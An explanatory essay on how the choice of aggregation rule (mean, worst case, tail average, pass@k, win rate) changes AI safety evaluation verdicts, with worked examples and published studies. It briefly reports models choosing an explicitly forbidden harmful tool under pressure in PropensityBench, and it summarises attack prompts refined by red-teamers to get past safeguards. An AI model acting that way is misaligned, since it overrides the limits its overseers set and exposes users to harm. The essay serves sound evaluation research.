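# Choosing aggregation rules for AI safety evaluations before or after seeing the results

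## From many test results to one verdict

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades the replies and combines the grades into a score. Developers consult these scores before releasing a model, and lawmakers have started to rely on them too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in several key provisions.

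One evaluation can produce thousands of grades, but a release decision is a yes or a no. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the grades into one score. Most people would use the average, but an evaluator could also take the worst result, average the worst few per cent, or calculate the chance that the model does something harmful at least once in ten tries. All of these rules are defensible, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same data, so it matters who chose the rule and when.

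### Attempts, items and benchmarks

An item is one test case, such as a prompt or a coding task. An attempt is one run of the model on one item. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Some variation remains even when the evaluator turns this randomness off, for instance because of how a provider's servers batch requests. *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends several attempts per item. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

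A grader then marks each attempt. The grader may be a person, a simple program or a second language model with a marking scheme. The mark is often 1 or 0, and in a test of harmful behaviour, 1 might mean the reply was harmful.

Inspect, the evaluation software published by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), first combines the scores from repeated attempts at each item, then combines the results across items, according to UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. The default for the first step is the mean, but UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists many alternatives, including the maximum, the most common mark, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k). The evaluator's choice among these can change the score substantially, even for a single prompt. If a model gives a harmful reply on two of five attempts, and harmful replies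 are marked 1 and others 0, the mean is 0.4, the maximum is 1 and the most common mark is 0.

Many evaluations also include several wordings of the same item, and the results for these, which can differ widely, need combining too. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned them against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while the researchers put the models under pressure, for example with deadlines or scarce resources. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time. That rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool an innocent-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged. Averaging the two versions gives about 38%, while taking the worse one gives 59%.

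The next step is to combine the items, which often fall into categories. For example, a model might give harmful replies to none of a benchmark's 90 fraud prompts and half of its 10 weapons prompts. Pooling all the prompts gives a harm rate of 5%, while averaging the two category rates gives 25%. Inspect offers both calculations and pools by default.

The same issue arises when evaluators combine whole tasks or benchmarks into one score. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, has a leaderboard that averages across them, so a task about sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* and complain that researchers seldom think through or explain such decisions. They also cite a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified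 34.5% of darker-skinned women compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The last step is the verdict, which the evaluator reaches by comparing the final score with a pass mark. That score already reflects a lot of judgement, and some of the choices behind it may not have been deliberate. For example, unless the evaluator names a headline figure, Inspect displays the first metric in the list.

### When a high score is bad news

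Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. If the capability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, a high score is a warning, and a model passes by scoring below the threshold. Evaluators often compare scores with human performance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, compares scores on VCT, a test of virology skills, with the 22.0% that human experts achieve.

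Safety evaluations, in the narrow sense, measure how often a model does harm. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy centre at Georgetown University, also uses the term for tests of dangerous capabilities. Researchers call the underlying tendency to do harm a propensity, and Sehwag and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it would do. In their two-tool design, the model can do the task with either tool, so its choice reflects inclination more than skill.

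Safety and capability evaluations are easy to confuse in practice. A model that refuses every question about pathogens does perfectly on a safety evaluation but poorly on a capability evaluation, where each refusal counts as a wrong answer even though the model may know the right one. Evaluators who want to know the upper limit of a model's ability therefore rework their prompts until the model stops refusing, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats as part of "capability elicitation".

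Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more skill generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. An investor, for example, can lose out by being reckless or by being too cautious to act. The same researchers also object that evaluators often reduce a propensity to one figure, which changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark. PropensityBench is open to this objection, at least if one looks only at its overall "PropensityScore", which covers 5,874 tasks (979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure).

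Whom a rule favours also depends on the kind of evaluation. A developer who wants to advertise a model's programming skill benefits from pass@k, because the model needs only one good attempt. If the same developer wants to show that the model cannot write working malware, the mean is more favourable, and pass^k is more favourable still, since a model that succeeds nine times out of ten can still get a low score under it. No rule is therefore strict for every evaluation. In a test for dangerous capabilities or harmful behaviour, the stricter rule is the one that gives the higher score.

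### What exactly is the score an estimate of?

Batalis (2026) suggests in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that readers treat AI safety evaluations like any other laboratory experiment, and ask what the experimenter measured and which claims the measurement supports. Statisticians make the first question precise by specifying an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including how its results are summarised.

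The idea is well established in drug trials. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapted it for AI from international guidelines on clinical trials. In their version an evaluator has to specify four things:

- the scope, meaning the population of situations the result is about (say, requests that real users make about medicines)
- how the data are collected and handled, including what happens to replies that graders disagree on
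- the metric applied to each case, such as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless
- the aggregation, such as a mean over all the cases

The fourth entry is the important one here. An evaluator who replaces the mean with the worst case has changed the estimand, even if everything else stays the same. A mean harm rate of 4% and a rate of 40% on the worst prompt can both be exactly right because they are different quantities, like a town's average income and its lowest income.

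Changing the scope can have the same effect. Binette and Reiter compare two small language models on a test of following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b succeeded on 80% and 45%. If the two levels count equally, Mistral leads 62.5% to 62%, but if the test has twice as many easy questions as hard ones, Llama leads by more than two points. Evaluators have to decide which questions count, and how much, before they can say which model is better at formatting.

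Even an evaluator who uses a plain average must choose which kind of accuracy to estimate. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The point estimates are similar, but their uncertainties differ because the uncertainty in the second includes the effect of which questions happened to be in the benchmark. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, so the choice of measure can determine whether an evaluator declares a winner.

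### Two models, ten prompts

An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. A safety evaluation has ten prompts. Model A gives a harmful reply to each prompt with probability 0.05. Model B gives a harmful reply to the tenth prompt with probability 0.40 and never gives one to the other nine. A model passes if its score is below 0.10. The example treats the harmful-reply probabilities as known, but a real evaluator would have to estimate them from repeated attempts.

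The mean is 0.05 for model A and 0.04 for model B (0.40 divided by ten). On the worst prompt, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.40. A tail average is the mean of a stated share of the results, counted from the worst. For the worst 20%, which is two prompts here, it is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B (the average of 0.40 and 0).

If attempts are independent, the probability that model A gives no harmful reply in ten attempts at a prompt is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. Its probability of giving at least one is therefore 0.401 for each of the ten prompts. For model B's weak prompt, that probability is 1 − 0.60¹⁰, or 0.994. For its other nine prompts it is zero, so B's average over the ten prompts is 0.099.

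| Aggregation rule | Model A | Model B | Who passes at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | 0.05 | 0.04 | Both |
| Worst prompt | 0.05 | 0.40 | A only |
| Average of the worst two prompts | 0.05 | 0.20 | A only |
| Chance of harm within ten attempts, averaged over prompts | 0.401 | 0.099 | B only |

Each rule is valid for a different kind of user. The mean describes someone who sends one random prompt, and for that person the models are nearly the same. The worst prompt describes someone who already knows where the model is weak, and B is far more dangerous with that user. The last row describes someone who keeps retrying one request drawn at random from the ten. Model A eventually complies in about 40% of cases, while Model B almost never does, because retrying doesn't help on nine of the ten requests.

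The details of a rule also affect the verdict. With two attempts per prompt instead of ten, model A scores 0.0975 and passes; with three it scores 0.143 and fails. Model B passes however many attempts the evaluator allows, because nine of its ten prompts score zero, which keeps its average below 0.10. If the attacker may try all ten prompts ten times each, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 0.994 for both models, and both fail. Changing the pass mark to 0.045 would also change the verdicts, since only B would pass on the mean.

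The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. This sensible advice would rule out relying on the first row alone. But it doesn't settle the verdict, because the worst-prompt and ten-attempt results both measure risk and lead to verdicts against different models.

All four rows come from the same test, and an evaluator who has kept the replies can calculate them in seconds. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect can also score replies after the run. This later step reuses the metrics declared for the run, but the evaluator could use the saved replies for any other calculation. Outsiders usually have less to work with. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. *AI Evaluation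 Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a 2026 position paper, argues for publishing every response and comes with an archive of 10 million responses. Without such records, a reader who sees "harm rate 0.04, pass" cannot work out the 0.40.

Suppose model B's developer reports the mean and announces a pass. The arithmetic is correct whether the developer chose the mean before or after seeing the other three rows, but the timing may still matter. Clinical researchers and psychologists have faced the same problem and address it with pre-registration, which means depositing a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, scoring and analysis before seeing the results. The plan normally names the one measure that will decide the verdict, called the primary outcome, so that anyone can later check whether the researchers kept to it.

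## Average scores

An average multiplies each result by a weight and adds up the products. If item *i* has result *xᵢ* and weight *wᵢ*, and the weights sum to 1, the weighted mean is *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*. In a plain average over *n* items, every weight is 1/*n*. But an evaluator with several benchmarks or categories of prompt can choose other weights and still call the score "the average".

### Pooling items or averaging benchmarks

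Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 2% of the 900 items in benchmark X and 30% of the 100 items in benchmark Y. Pooling all 1,000 items gives 18 + 30 = 48 unsafe replies, or 4.8%, while averaging the two benchmark rates gives 16%. If the model has to score below 10%, it passes with pooling but fails with averaging. The two methods differ only in their weights. Pooling gives every item a weight of 1/1,000, while averaging gives each X item 1/1,800 and each Y item 1/200, so a Y item counts nine times as much as an X item. The model fails once Y gets about 29% of the total weight.

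Both methods are somewhat arbitrary. Pooling weights each benchmark by its size, and a benchmark may be large only because its questions were easy to write. Averaging by benchmark depends on how the items are divided into benchmarks. If Y's publisher split it into two benchmarks of 50 items, each with the same 30% rate, the average would rise from 16% to almost 21% even though the replies were the same.

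In *Average Column*, a discussion thread about the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of language models), DaytonaPhil called the leaderboard's average "statistically invalid" and asked for it to be removed. The maintainers agreed that the benchmarks differed in size, but said they wanted to average across "capabilities" and would keep the column.

Leaving something out of an average gives it a weight of zero. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, covers 57 subjects. Two leaderboards from HELM, Stanford University's suite of language-model evaluations, often show different MMLU scores for the same model because one uses all 57 subjects and the other uses five (Mai and Liang, 2024, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*).

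HELM's designers also grouped some datasets before averaging, so that a skill with many datasets wouldn't dominate the result. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, doubted that this helped. They found that datasets in the same group ranked models no more alike than datasets from different groups. In their simulations of equally reasonable dataset choices, the top two models swapped places 22% of the time with grouping and 14% without it.

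Changing the weights doesn't always change the ranking much. *DashArena* (2026) ranks eight models on how well they build interactive data dashboards. Giving every task equal weight left the ranking unchanged, and giving every topic equal weight swapped only two models whose scores were too close to separate. This is reassuring for choosing the best model, but less so for a pass-or-fail decision, because new weights can push every model over the pass mark without changing their order.

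### Mean win rate

Benchmarks often use different scales, which makes their raw scores awkward to average. The mean win rate avoids this problem by using only comparisons between models. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the other models that a given model beats, then averages those shares across benchmarks. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, shows that the result is the model's average rank, rescaled. With *M* models and an average rank of *R*, the mean win rate is 1 − (*R* − 1)/(*M* − 1).

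A model's score depends on which other models it is ranked against. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks, so it leads by 0.6 to 0.4. B's developer then enters model C, a smaller version of B. C does slightly worse than B on every benchmark but still beats A on the two where B does. A now beats both rivals on three benchmarks and neither on the other two, so its score stays at 0.6. B beats one of its two rivals on three benchmarks and both on the other two, so its score rises to (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7. B now leads, although A and B gave the same answers as before.

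HELM used the mean win rate for its main ranking. Perlitz and colleagues found that its top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was in the table. They expect this to be common, since developers often release one model in several sizes, and point out that a developer could exploit it by entering many near-copies of a model.

The mean win rate does make it harder to cheat by training a model on some of a benchmark's subjects. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a table of 22 models. The median model would need training on 16 subjects (28%) under the ordinary mean and 44.5 (78%) under the mean win rate. A huge gain on one subject can raise an ordinary mean a lot, but it raises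 the mean win rate only until the model beats every other model on that subject.

The mean win rate is a poor basis for a safety verdict because a pass mark needs an absolute score, and the win rate discards the level of harm. If one model gives unsafe replies to 29% of prompts on every benchmark and all its rivals do so on 30%, it has a perfect win rate of 1.

### Expected harm

The best argument for the mean is that it can estimate how much harm a model will do. Suppose users send requests of type *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the model replies harmfully with probability *rᵢ*, and every harmful reply does the same damage *h*. The expected harm per request is then *h* × (*p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …*). If the evaluator draws test items at random from real requests, common requests appear in the test more often, so the unweighted mean of the results estimates the sum in brackets.

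Multiplying the average harm rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful replies. A rate of 4.8% over a million requests means about 48,000 harmful replies. This works even if failures come in clusters, because expected values add even when the events aren't independent. The total can't be calculated from a worst-case score.

The argument holds only if test items resemble real use, though, and in safety benchmarks they rarely do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known types of risk with predetermined triggers, such as fixed jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and that 68% tested only isolated single exchanges. They recommend calling a benchmark's result an "empirical rate" rather than a "probability". When they combined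 benchmark failure rates with estimates of how common the risky requests are, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk.

The same adjustment would change the result for benchmarks X and Y. If one real request in 1,000 resembles the items in Y and the rest resemble those in X, about 2.03% of replies in use are unsafe, well below both the pooled average of 4.8% and the per-benchmark average of 16%.

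The argument also assumes that all harmful replies are equally bad. An evaluator can relax this assumption by multiplying each result by its severity. This still gives a weighted mean, but the effect can be drastic. If an unsafe reply to a Y request does 1,000 times as much damage as one to an X request, the rare Y requests account for about 94% of the expected harm. The evaluator would need a reasonable estimate of that factor, and few benchmarks provide one. Only 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Even a graded scale isn't enough by itself, because averaging marks from 1 to 5 assumes that the step from 1 to 2 adds as much harm as the step from 4 to 5.

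Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with figures for prevalence and financial loss, and estimated the annual liability of a medium-sized platform at around $10,000. But routine legal liability is much easier to price than a contribution to a biological attack.

Finally, the argument assumes that harms add up. A thousand rude replies may be about a thousand times as bad as one, but a working recipe for a pathogen could do most of its damage the first time it leaks, and good behaviour elsewhere doesn't compensate for it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an invented example of such a case, in which a law firm tests an AI research assistant. The firm will accept a rate of defective memos below 3%. But if even one citation that doesn't lead to a source gets past the lawyers' review, the assistant fails for that type of request, however low the overall defect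 rate.

The mean is a good rule for frequent, modest harms when the developer has data on real use. For rare and catastrophic harms, the weights affect the mean more than any test result does, and evaluators mostly have to guess the weights.

### Changes that cancel out

A mean can also mislead when an evaluator compares two sets of results, such as those from before and after an update. The net change is the average of the changes on individual items, so gains and losses cancel. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, avoids this. If the success rate rises by 20 percentage points on one item and falls by 20 on another, the net change is zero, but the average size of the changes is 20 points.

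Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured both quantities for eight models on four benchmarks. They compared each model's answers with and without long strings of nonsense words before the questions, using 20 attempts per question in each condition. GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was the same in both conditions to the nearest tenth of a point. But on the 10% of questions where its accuracy fell most, it fell by about 20 points, even after a correction for chance.

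Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds reports a median net change, ignoring its sign, of 0.68 percentage points and a median item-level change of 6.78 points. Part of the item-level change is noise, because random variation between attempts always adds to a measure that ignores direction. Zhang and colleagues report noise-corrected figures whose median is about 4 points, still roughly six times the net change. Reynolds also warns against treating the 32 comparisons as independent, since they share questions and some of the models are related.

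Unlike adding meaningless text, upgrading a model is a routine change, and businesses have to make it when a developer retires the old version. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) followed 900 items through three upgrades among OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 tests of following instructions. Xu and Wu sent each item to each model 50 times and counted it as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and a statistical test, corrected for the number of items, indicated that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to simulate upgrades with no effect, this procedure flagged no items.

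Of the 2,700 comparisons across the three upgrades, 255 showed a reliable improvement and 202 showed a reliable decline. The table breaks these down using the response counts and shares that Xu and Wu published.

| Upgrade | Change in pooled accuracy | Items improved | Items regressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +2.7 points | 92 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 points | 67 | 77 |
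| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.8 points | 96 | 69 |

A company that looked only at the average would have welcomed the first upgrade, although the new model had become markedly less reliable on 56 items. The third row reuses the responses behind the first two, so the 202 regressions aren't all on different items. The rates would probably be lower on many other tests. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because an item that every model always gets right can't reveal a change.

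Detecting these regressions takes many attempts at each item. With one attempt per item and model, Xu and Wu's test would have found none of the 457 reliable changes. The size of a regression also depends on the grading. Accuracy on the instruction-following items fell by 3.9 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that allows differences in surface formatting. The larger drop would matter to a company whose software needs an exact format, though a person reading the replies might never notice it.

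These items all test capability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. An update could leave a model's overall harm rate unchanged while making it refuse more requests for insults and comply with more requests for weapons advice.

Item-level change doesn't reveal every problem, however. Reynolds constructs a set of 100 items, ten of which have a high expected loss both before and after an update. No item's loss changes, so the net change and the item-level change are both zero, even though the ten serious failures remain. To find them, an evaluator has to look at how bad the worst items are, whether or not they have changed.

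## Worst-case and tail-weighted scores

Some aggregation rules use only the most harmful results, or give them most of the weight. The simplest is the maximum. If a higher result means more harm, the worst-case score of a set of results is the highest one. (Some evaluators score safety instead, so that higher is better, and then the worst case is the minimum.)

A "worst-case" score means little until the evaluator specifies the set from which the worst result is taken. The worst of ten attempts at a prompt, the worst of five rewordings, the worst prompt in a benchmark and the worst category of prompts are all different scores. An evaluator can also take the maximum at one level and the mean at the next, for example by finding the worst rewording of each prompt and then averaging over the prompts. This is often called a worst-case score too, although a model can do well on it while failing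 one prompt every time.

### Between the mean and the maximum

The tail average from the ten-prompt example is less extreme than a maximum. If the results run from *x₁* (most harmful) to *xₙ* (least harmful) and the chosen share is *s*, it covers the worst *m* = *s* × *n* of them:

tail average = (*x₁* + *x₂* + … + *xₘ*) / *m*

Financial analysts call this conditional value at risk (CVaR) and usually label it by the share they leave out, so CVaR₉₅ is the average over the worst 5%. Averaging over 100% of the results gives the ordinary mean, and averaging over a share so small that *m* = 1 gives the maximum.

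Log-sum-exp also runs from the mean to the maximum, but it keeps every result and gives the harmful ones extra influence:

LSE = *τ* × ln[(*e*^(*x₁*/*τ*) + … + *e*^(*xₙ*/*τ*)) / *n*]

When the setting *τ* (tau) is small, the exponential of the largest result dominates the sum, and the logarithm brings the total back to the original scale, close to the maximum. When *τ* is large, all the results count about equally and the formula approaches the mean. For example, three results of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.37 and a maximum of 0.9. Log-sum-exp gives 0.44 at *τ* = 1, 0.69 at *τ* = 0.2 and 0.85 at *τ* = 0.05.

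The same *τ* can behave very differently on a longer list, because the score can fall short of the maximum by as much as *τ* × ln *n*. With 900 results of 0.1 and a single 0.9, *τ* = 0.2 gives 0.11, which is close to the mean. So an evaluator who says only "we used log-sum-exp" has told the reader very little about how close the score is to the maximum.

### Rare disasters and determined attackers

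One of the two main arguments for concentrating on the worst results is that a few failures may do most of the damage, as with the leaked pathogen recipe. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but that a safety claim has to rule out the remaining 0.1%.

A worst-case rule stops an evaluator from averaging away a disastrous reply that turned up in the test, but whether one turns up depends on the prompts. If one reply in 10,000 would be disastrous, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the worst score will then look just as reassuring as the average.

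The other argument is that attackers search for prompts that work, whereas an estimate of expected harm assumes that requests arrive with some known frequency. *AILuminate* (2025), a technical report on a safety benchmark, describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, whose tool iteratively improved attack prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The average over the starting prompts is close to irrelevant against an attacker who can do this.

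But the same is true, to a lesser extent, of the maximum over the starting prompts. PRISM Eval also found that techniques effective on one system often worked less well on others, so a fixed list of prompts will tend to miss a particular model's weak points. The worst result on a fixed list gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do, because a better attacker, or the same one with more attempts, might do more.

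The tail average can be interpreted as a weighted mean. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know which items attackers will favour, but assumes that no item is more than 20 times as common in real use as it is in the test. The most pessimistic weights that fit this assumption put everything on the worst 5% of items, so the weighted mean is the 5% tail average. This is a reasonable approach given that evaluators mostly have to guess the weights, although they still have to guess the limit of 20.

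### More testing, worse scores

A maximum can never fall as the evaluator adds results. Suppose each prompt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply. The same model then has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one harmful reply with 100 prompts, 63% with 1,000 and more than 99.9% with 10,000. Developers who test more thoroughly will therefore tend to report worse scores. Two models' worst results are comparable only if the models faced the same prompts, or at least the same number of prompts of similar difficulty.

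A tail average doesn't drift upwards as the test gets longer, because the worst 5% is always the same share of the results. But it depends on few results, only ten in a benchmark of 200 prompts. If a grader marks one harmless reply as harmful, the mean rises by 0.005 and the tail average can rise by 0.1. These mistakes also end up in the tail because the rule puts every reply marked harmful there.

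Luck can also raise a tail average. Model A in the ten-prompt example had a 5% chance of replying harmfully to any prompt. If it answers 1,000 prompts once each, about 50 replies will be harmful, which is enough to fill the worst 5%. The tail average of the replies is then about 1, even though no prompt has a harm probability above 0.05. To find out whether some prompts really are more likely to produce harmful replies, an evaluator has to try each prompt several times.

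When each item is marked only pass or fail, the tail average adds no new information, because it is the harm rate divided by the chosen share, up to a limit of 1. For the worst 5%, a harm rate of 2% becomes 0.4, and every rate from 5% upwards becomes 1. The rule can't reverse the order of two models, but it can hide the difference between them. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions, so most existing benchmarks would need graded severity or repeated attempts before a tail average was worth calculating.

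### When nothing goes wrong

Even when the worst result in a test is harmless, the true harm rate may be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So at 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a harm rate of up to 1%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

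In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that do still runs up to 27.8%. It comes from a slightly different formula than 3/*n*, which gives 30%.

The amount of testing needed becomes impractical for very rare events. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure Navaie uses as an analogy and explicitly not as a target for AI. To support that rate by testing alone, an airline would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

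The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and drawn at random from the population of interest. A thousand near-copies of one prompt count as far fewer than a thousand independent trials. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches for failures, because the attacker doesn't draw prompts at random.

### The Systemic Risk Index

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually direct comparison of these rules on real models. It presents the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard where users can switch between an average and a worst-case score. The index covers 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, in four areas from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and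 higher is safer.

The researchers first give each model the item as published, but leave that result out of the final score because the model may have seen the item in training. They then vary the item by paraphrasing it, switching it between formal and casual language, reframing it (for instance as "How would one do this?"), or asking the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, they use another language model to embed the request in a realistic scenario, with a job for the AI system, background documents and earlier messages.

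The average score is the mean of two figures, one for the four variations and one for the scenarios. The worst-case score is the average, over all items, of each item's lowest result across the variations and the scenario. This rule selects the worst version of each item but doesn't single out the worst items. A model that fails the same 5% of items in every version and passes all the others therefore scores 95 under both rules.

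Every model scores lower under the worst-case rule, by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct). Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a minimum can't be higher than the mean of the same results. A model that passes each of five wordings of an item with a probability of 0.88, independently of the others, passes all five only 53% of the time. Its score would drop by 35 points even if the wording made no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 averages 87.9 and drops only to 73.1, which suggests that it mostly fails the same items across wordings. The researchers could find out how much of each drop comes from the wording by having the models answer one wording five times and taking the minimum.

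The order of the models hardly changes. Of the 153 possible pairs, five swap places. The table gives all nine models whose rank changes.

| Model | Average score | Rank | Worst-case score (lowest version of each item) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 4 | 65.4 | 5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 83.5 | 5 | 65.9 | 4 |
| GLM 5 | 82.9 | 6 | 61.4 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3 | 7 | 61.9 | 6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 79.7 | 8 | 58.0 | 9 |
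| Grok 4.5 | 77.4 | 9 | 59.3 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 11 | 35.8 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 12 | 50.3 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 13 | 49.3 | 12 |

The first three swaps are between models within 2.4 points of each other under the average and within 1.4 points under the worst-case rule. The table of scores has no confidence intervals, so these swaps could easily be noise. Llama 3.1 8B, however, is level with Gemma and Qwen under the average but trails them by more than 13 points under the worst-case rule. Its averages for the variations and the scenarios are nearly identical (72.6 and 72.3), so for its worst-case score to be 35.8, it must be failing different items in different versions. Someone willing to rephrase a request a few times would get much further with Llama than with the other two, and the average does not show this.

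Changing the aggregation rule, like changing the weights, affects pass/fail verdicts more than rankings. With a hypothetical pass mark of 70, 13 of the 18 models pass on the average score and two pass on the worst-case score. A sensible evaluator would choose a pass mark to suit the rule. The difference becomes a problem if someone fixes the pass mark but leaves the rule open.

Some reworded items may no longer test the same thing as the originals. A human rater who did not know how the models had done compared 96 of the reworded items with their originals and judged that 83% tested the same harm. For harmful manipulation, the rater accepted only four of eight paraphrases and four of eight changes of register. A bad rewrite distorts a worst-case score more than an average, because it can determine an item's worst-case score by itself. The worst-case scores for manipulation therefore deserve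 less trust than those for loss of control, where the rater accepted 23 of 24 rewrites.

Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard. Seventeen said they could tell which rule the dashboard was showing, but only 14 said they understood how the choice of rule could change the interpretation of a ranking.

### SHARP and the worst 5%

The Systemic Risk Index takes minimums within items, while *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses the tail average across items as its main measure. *SHARP* tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects, with one reply per prompt, so the worst 5% is about 45 prompts for each model.

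Three language models act as judges and score each reply from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Log-sum-exp with *τ* = 0.2 combines the three judges, which leaves four harm scores, *h₁* to *h₄*. The researchers convert these into one figure they call cumulative log-risk:

*L* = −ln(1 − *h₁*) − ln(1 − *h₂*) − ln(1 − *h₃*) − ln(1 − *h₄*)

A tiny constant inside each logarithm avoids taking the log of zero. A harm score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6, so the scale already spreads out the scores of the most harmful replies before any tail averaging.

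In the published results, models with similar average risk also have similar tail risk, although the abstract says they can differ more than twofold in the tail. Any two models whose tail averages differ at least twofold also have means that differ at least 2.8-fold. The mean and the tail average rank the 11 models in the same order, except for one neighbouring pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows that pair together with the lowest-risk and highest-risk models.

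| Model | Mean log-risk (95% interval) | Average over the worst 5% of prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 (0.13 to 0.19) | 1.689 (1.31 to 2.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.782 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.499 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 (2.00 to 2.31) | 8.397 (6.89 to 10.17) |

The swap is probably noise, and the difference in means certainly looks like it, although Abhishek and colleagues describe the tail difference within the pair as meaningful. The intervals, which come from resampling the prompts 10,000 times, overlap heavily on both measures. The differences could still be significant, because all the models answered the same prompts and a paired comparison can be more precise. The published paired comparisons cover only the six most ambiguous pairs, which don't include this one. But if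 the two errors were unrelated, the tail difference of 0.28 would have a margin of about ±0.58, and pairing would have to cut that in half to make the difference significant. Pairing didn't narrow the margin at all for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the published pairs.

The paper also presents a "decision flip" between GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, even though the same table ranks them seventh and eighth, in that order, under both rules. Their tail difference of 0.45 also isn't statistically significant (paired interval −0.23 to 1.25).

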